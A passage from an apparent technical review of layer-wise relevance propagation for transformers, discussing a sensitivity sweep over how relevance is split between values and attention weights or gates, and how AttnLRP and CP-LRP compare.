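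Their sensitivity analysis is more informative. They assigned a share p of the relevance to the values and to the signal in each gated product, and the remaining 1 − p to the queries, keys and gates. At p = 1, no relevance reaches the attention weights or the gates, as in CP-LRP. At p = 0.5, the split is the same as in AttnLRP. Then, on a set of factual sentences for the model to complete, they zeroed tokens, or switched off heads and neurons, in order of relevance.

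For input tokens, the best results came from values of p between 0.5 and 0.7, so some relevance has to reach the attention weights and gates, but perhaps less than AttnLRP sends there. For heads and neurons, the best value was about 0.2, and results got sharply worse above it. This sweep comes from outside the group that developed AttnLRP, and AttnLRP's shares did better than CP-LRP's for both purposes. However, it changes attention and gates together, so, like a comparison of the two complete methods, it can't separate their effects.
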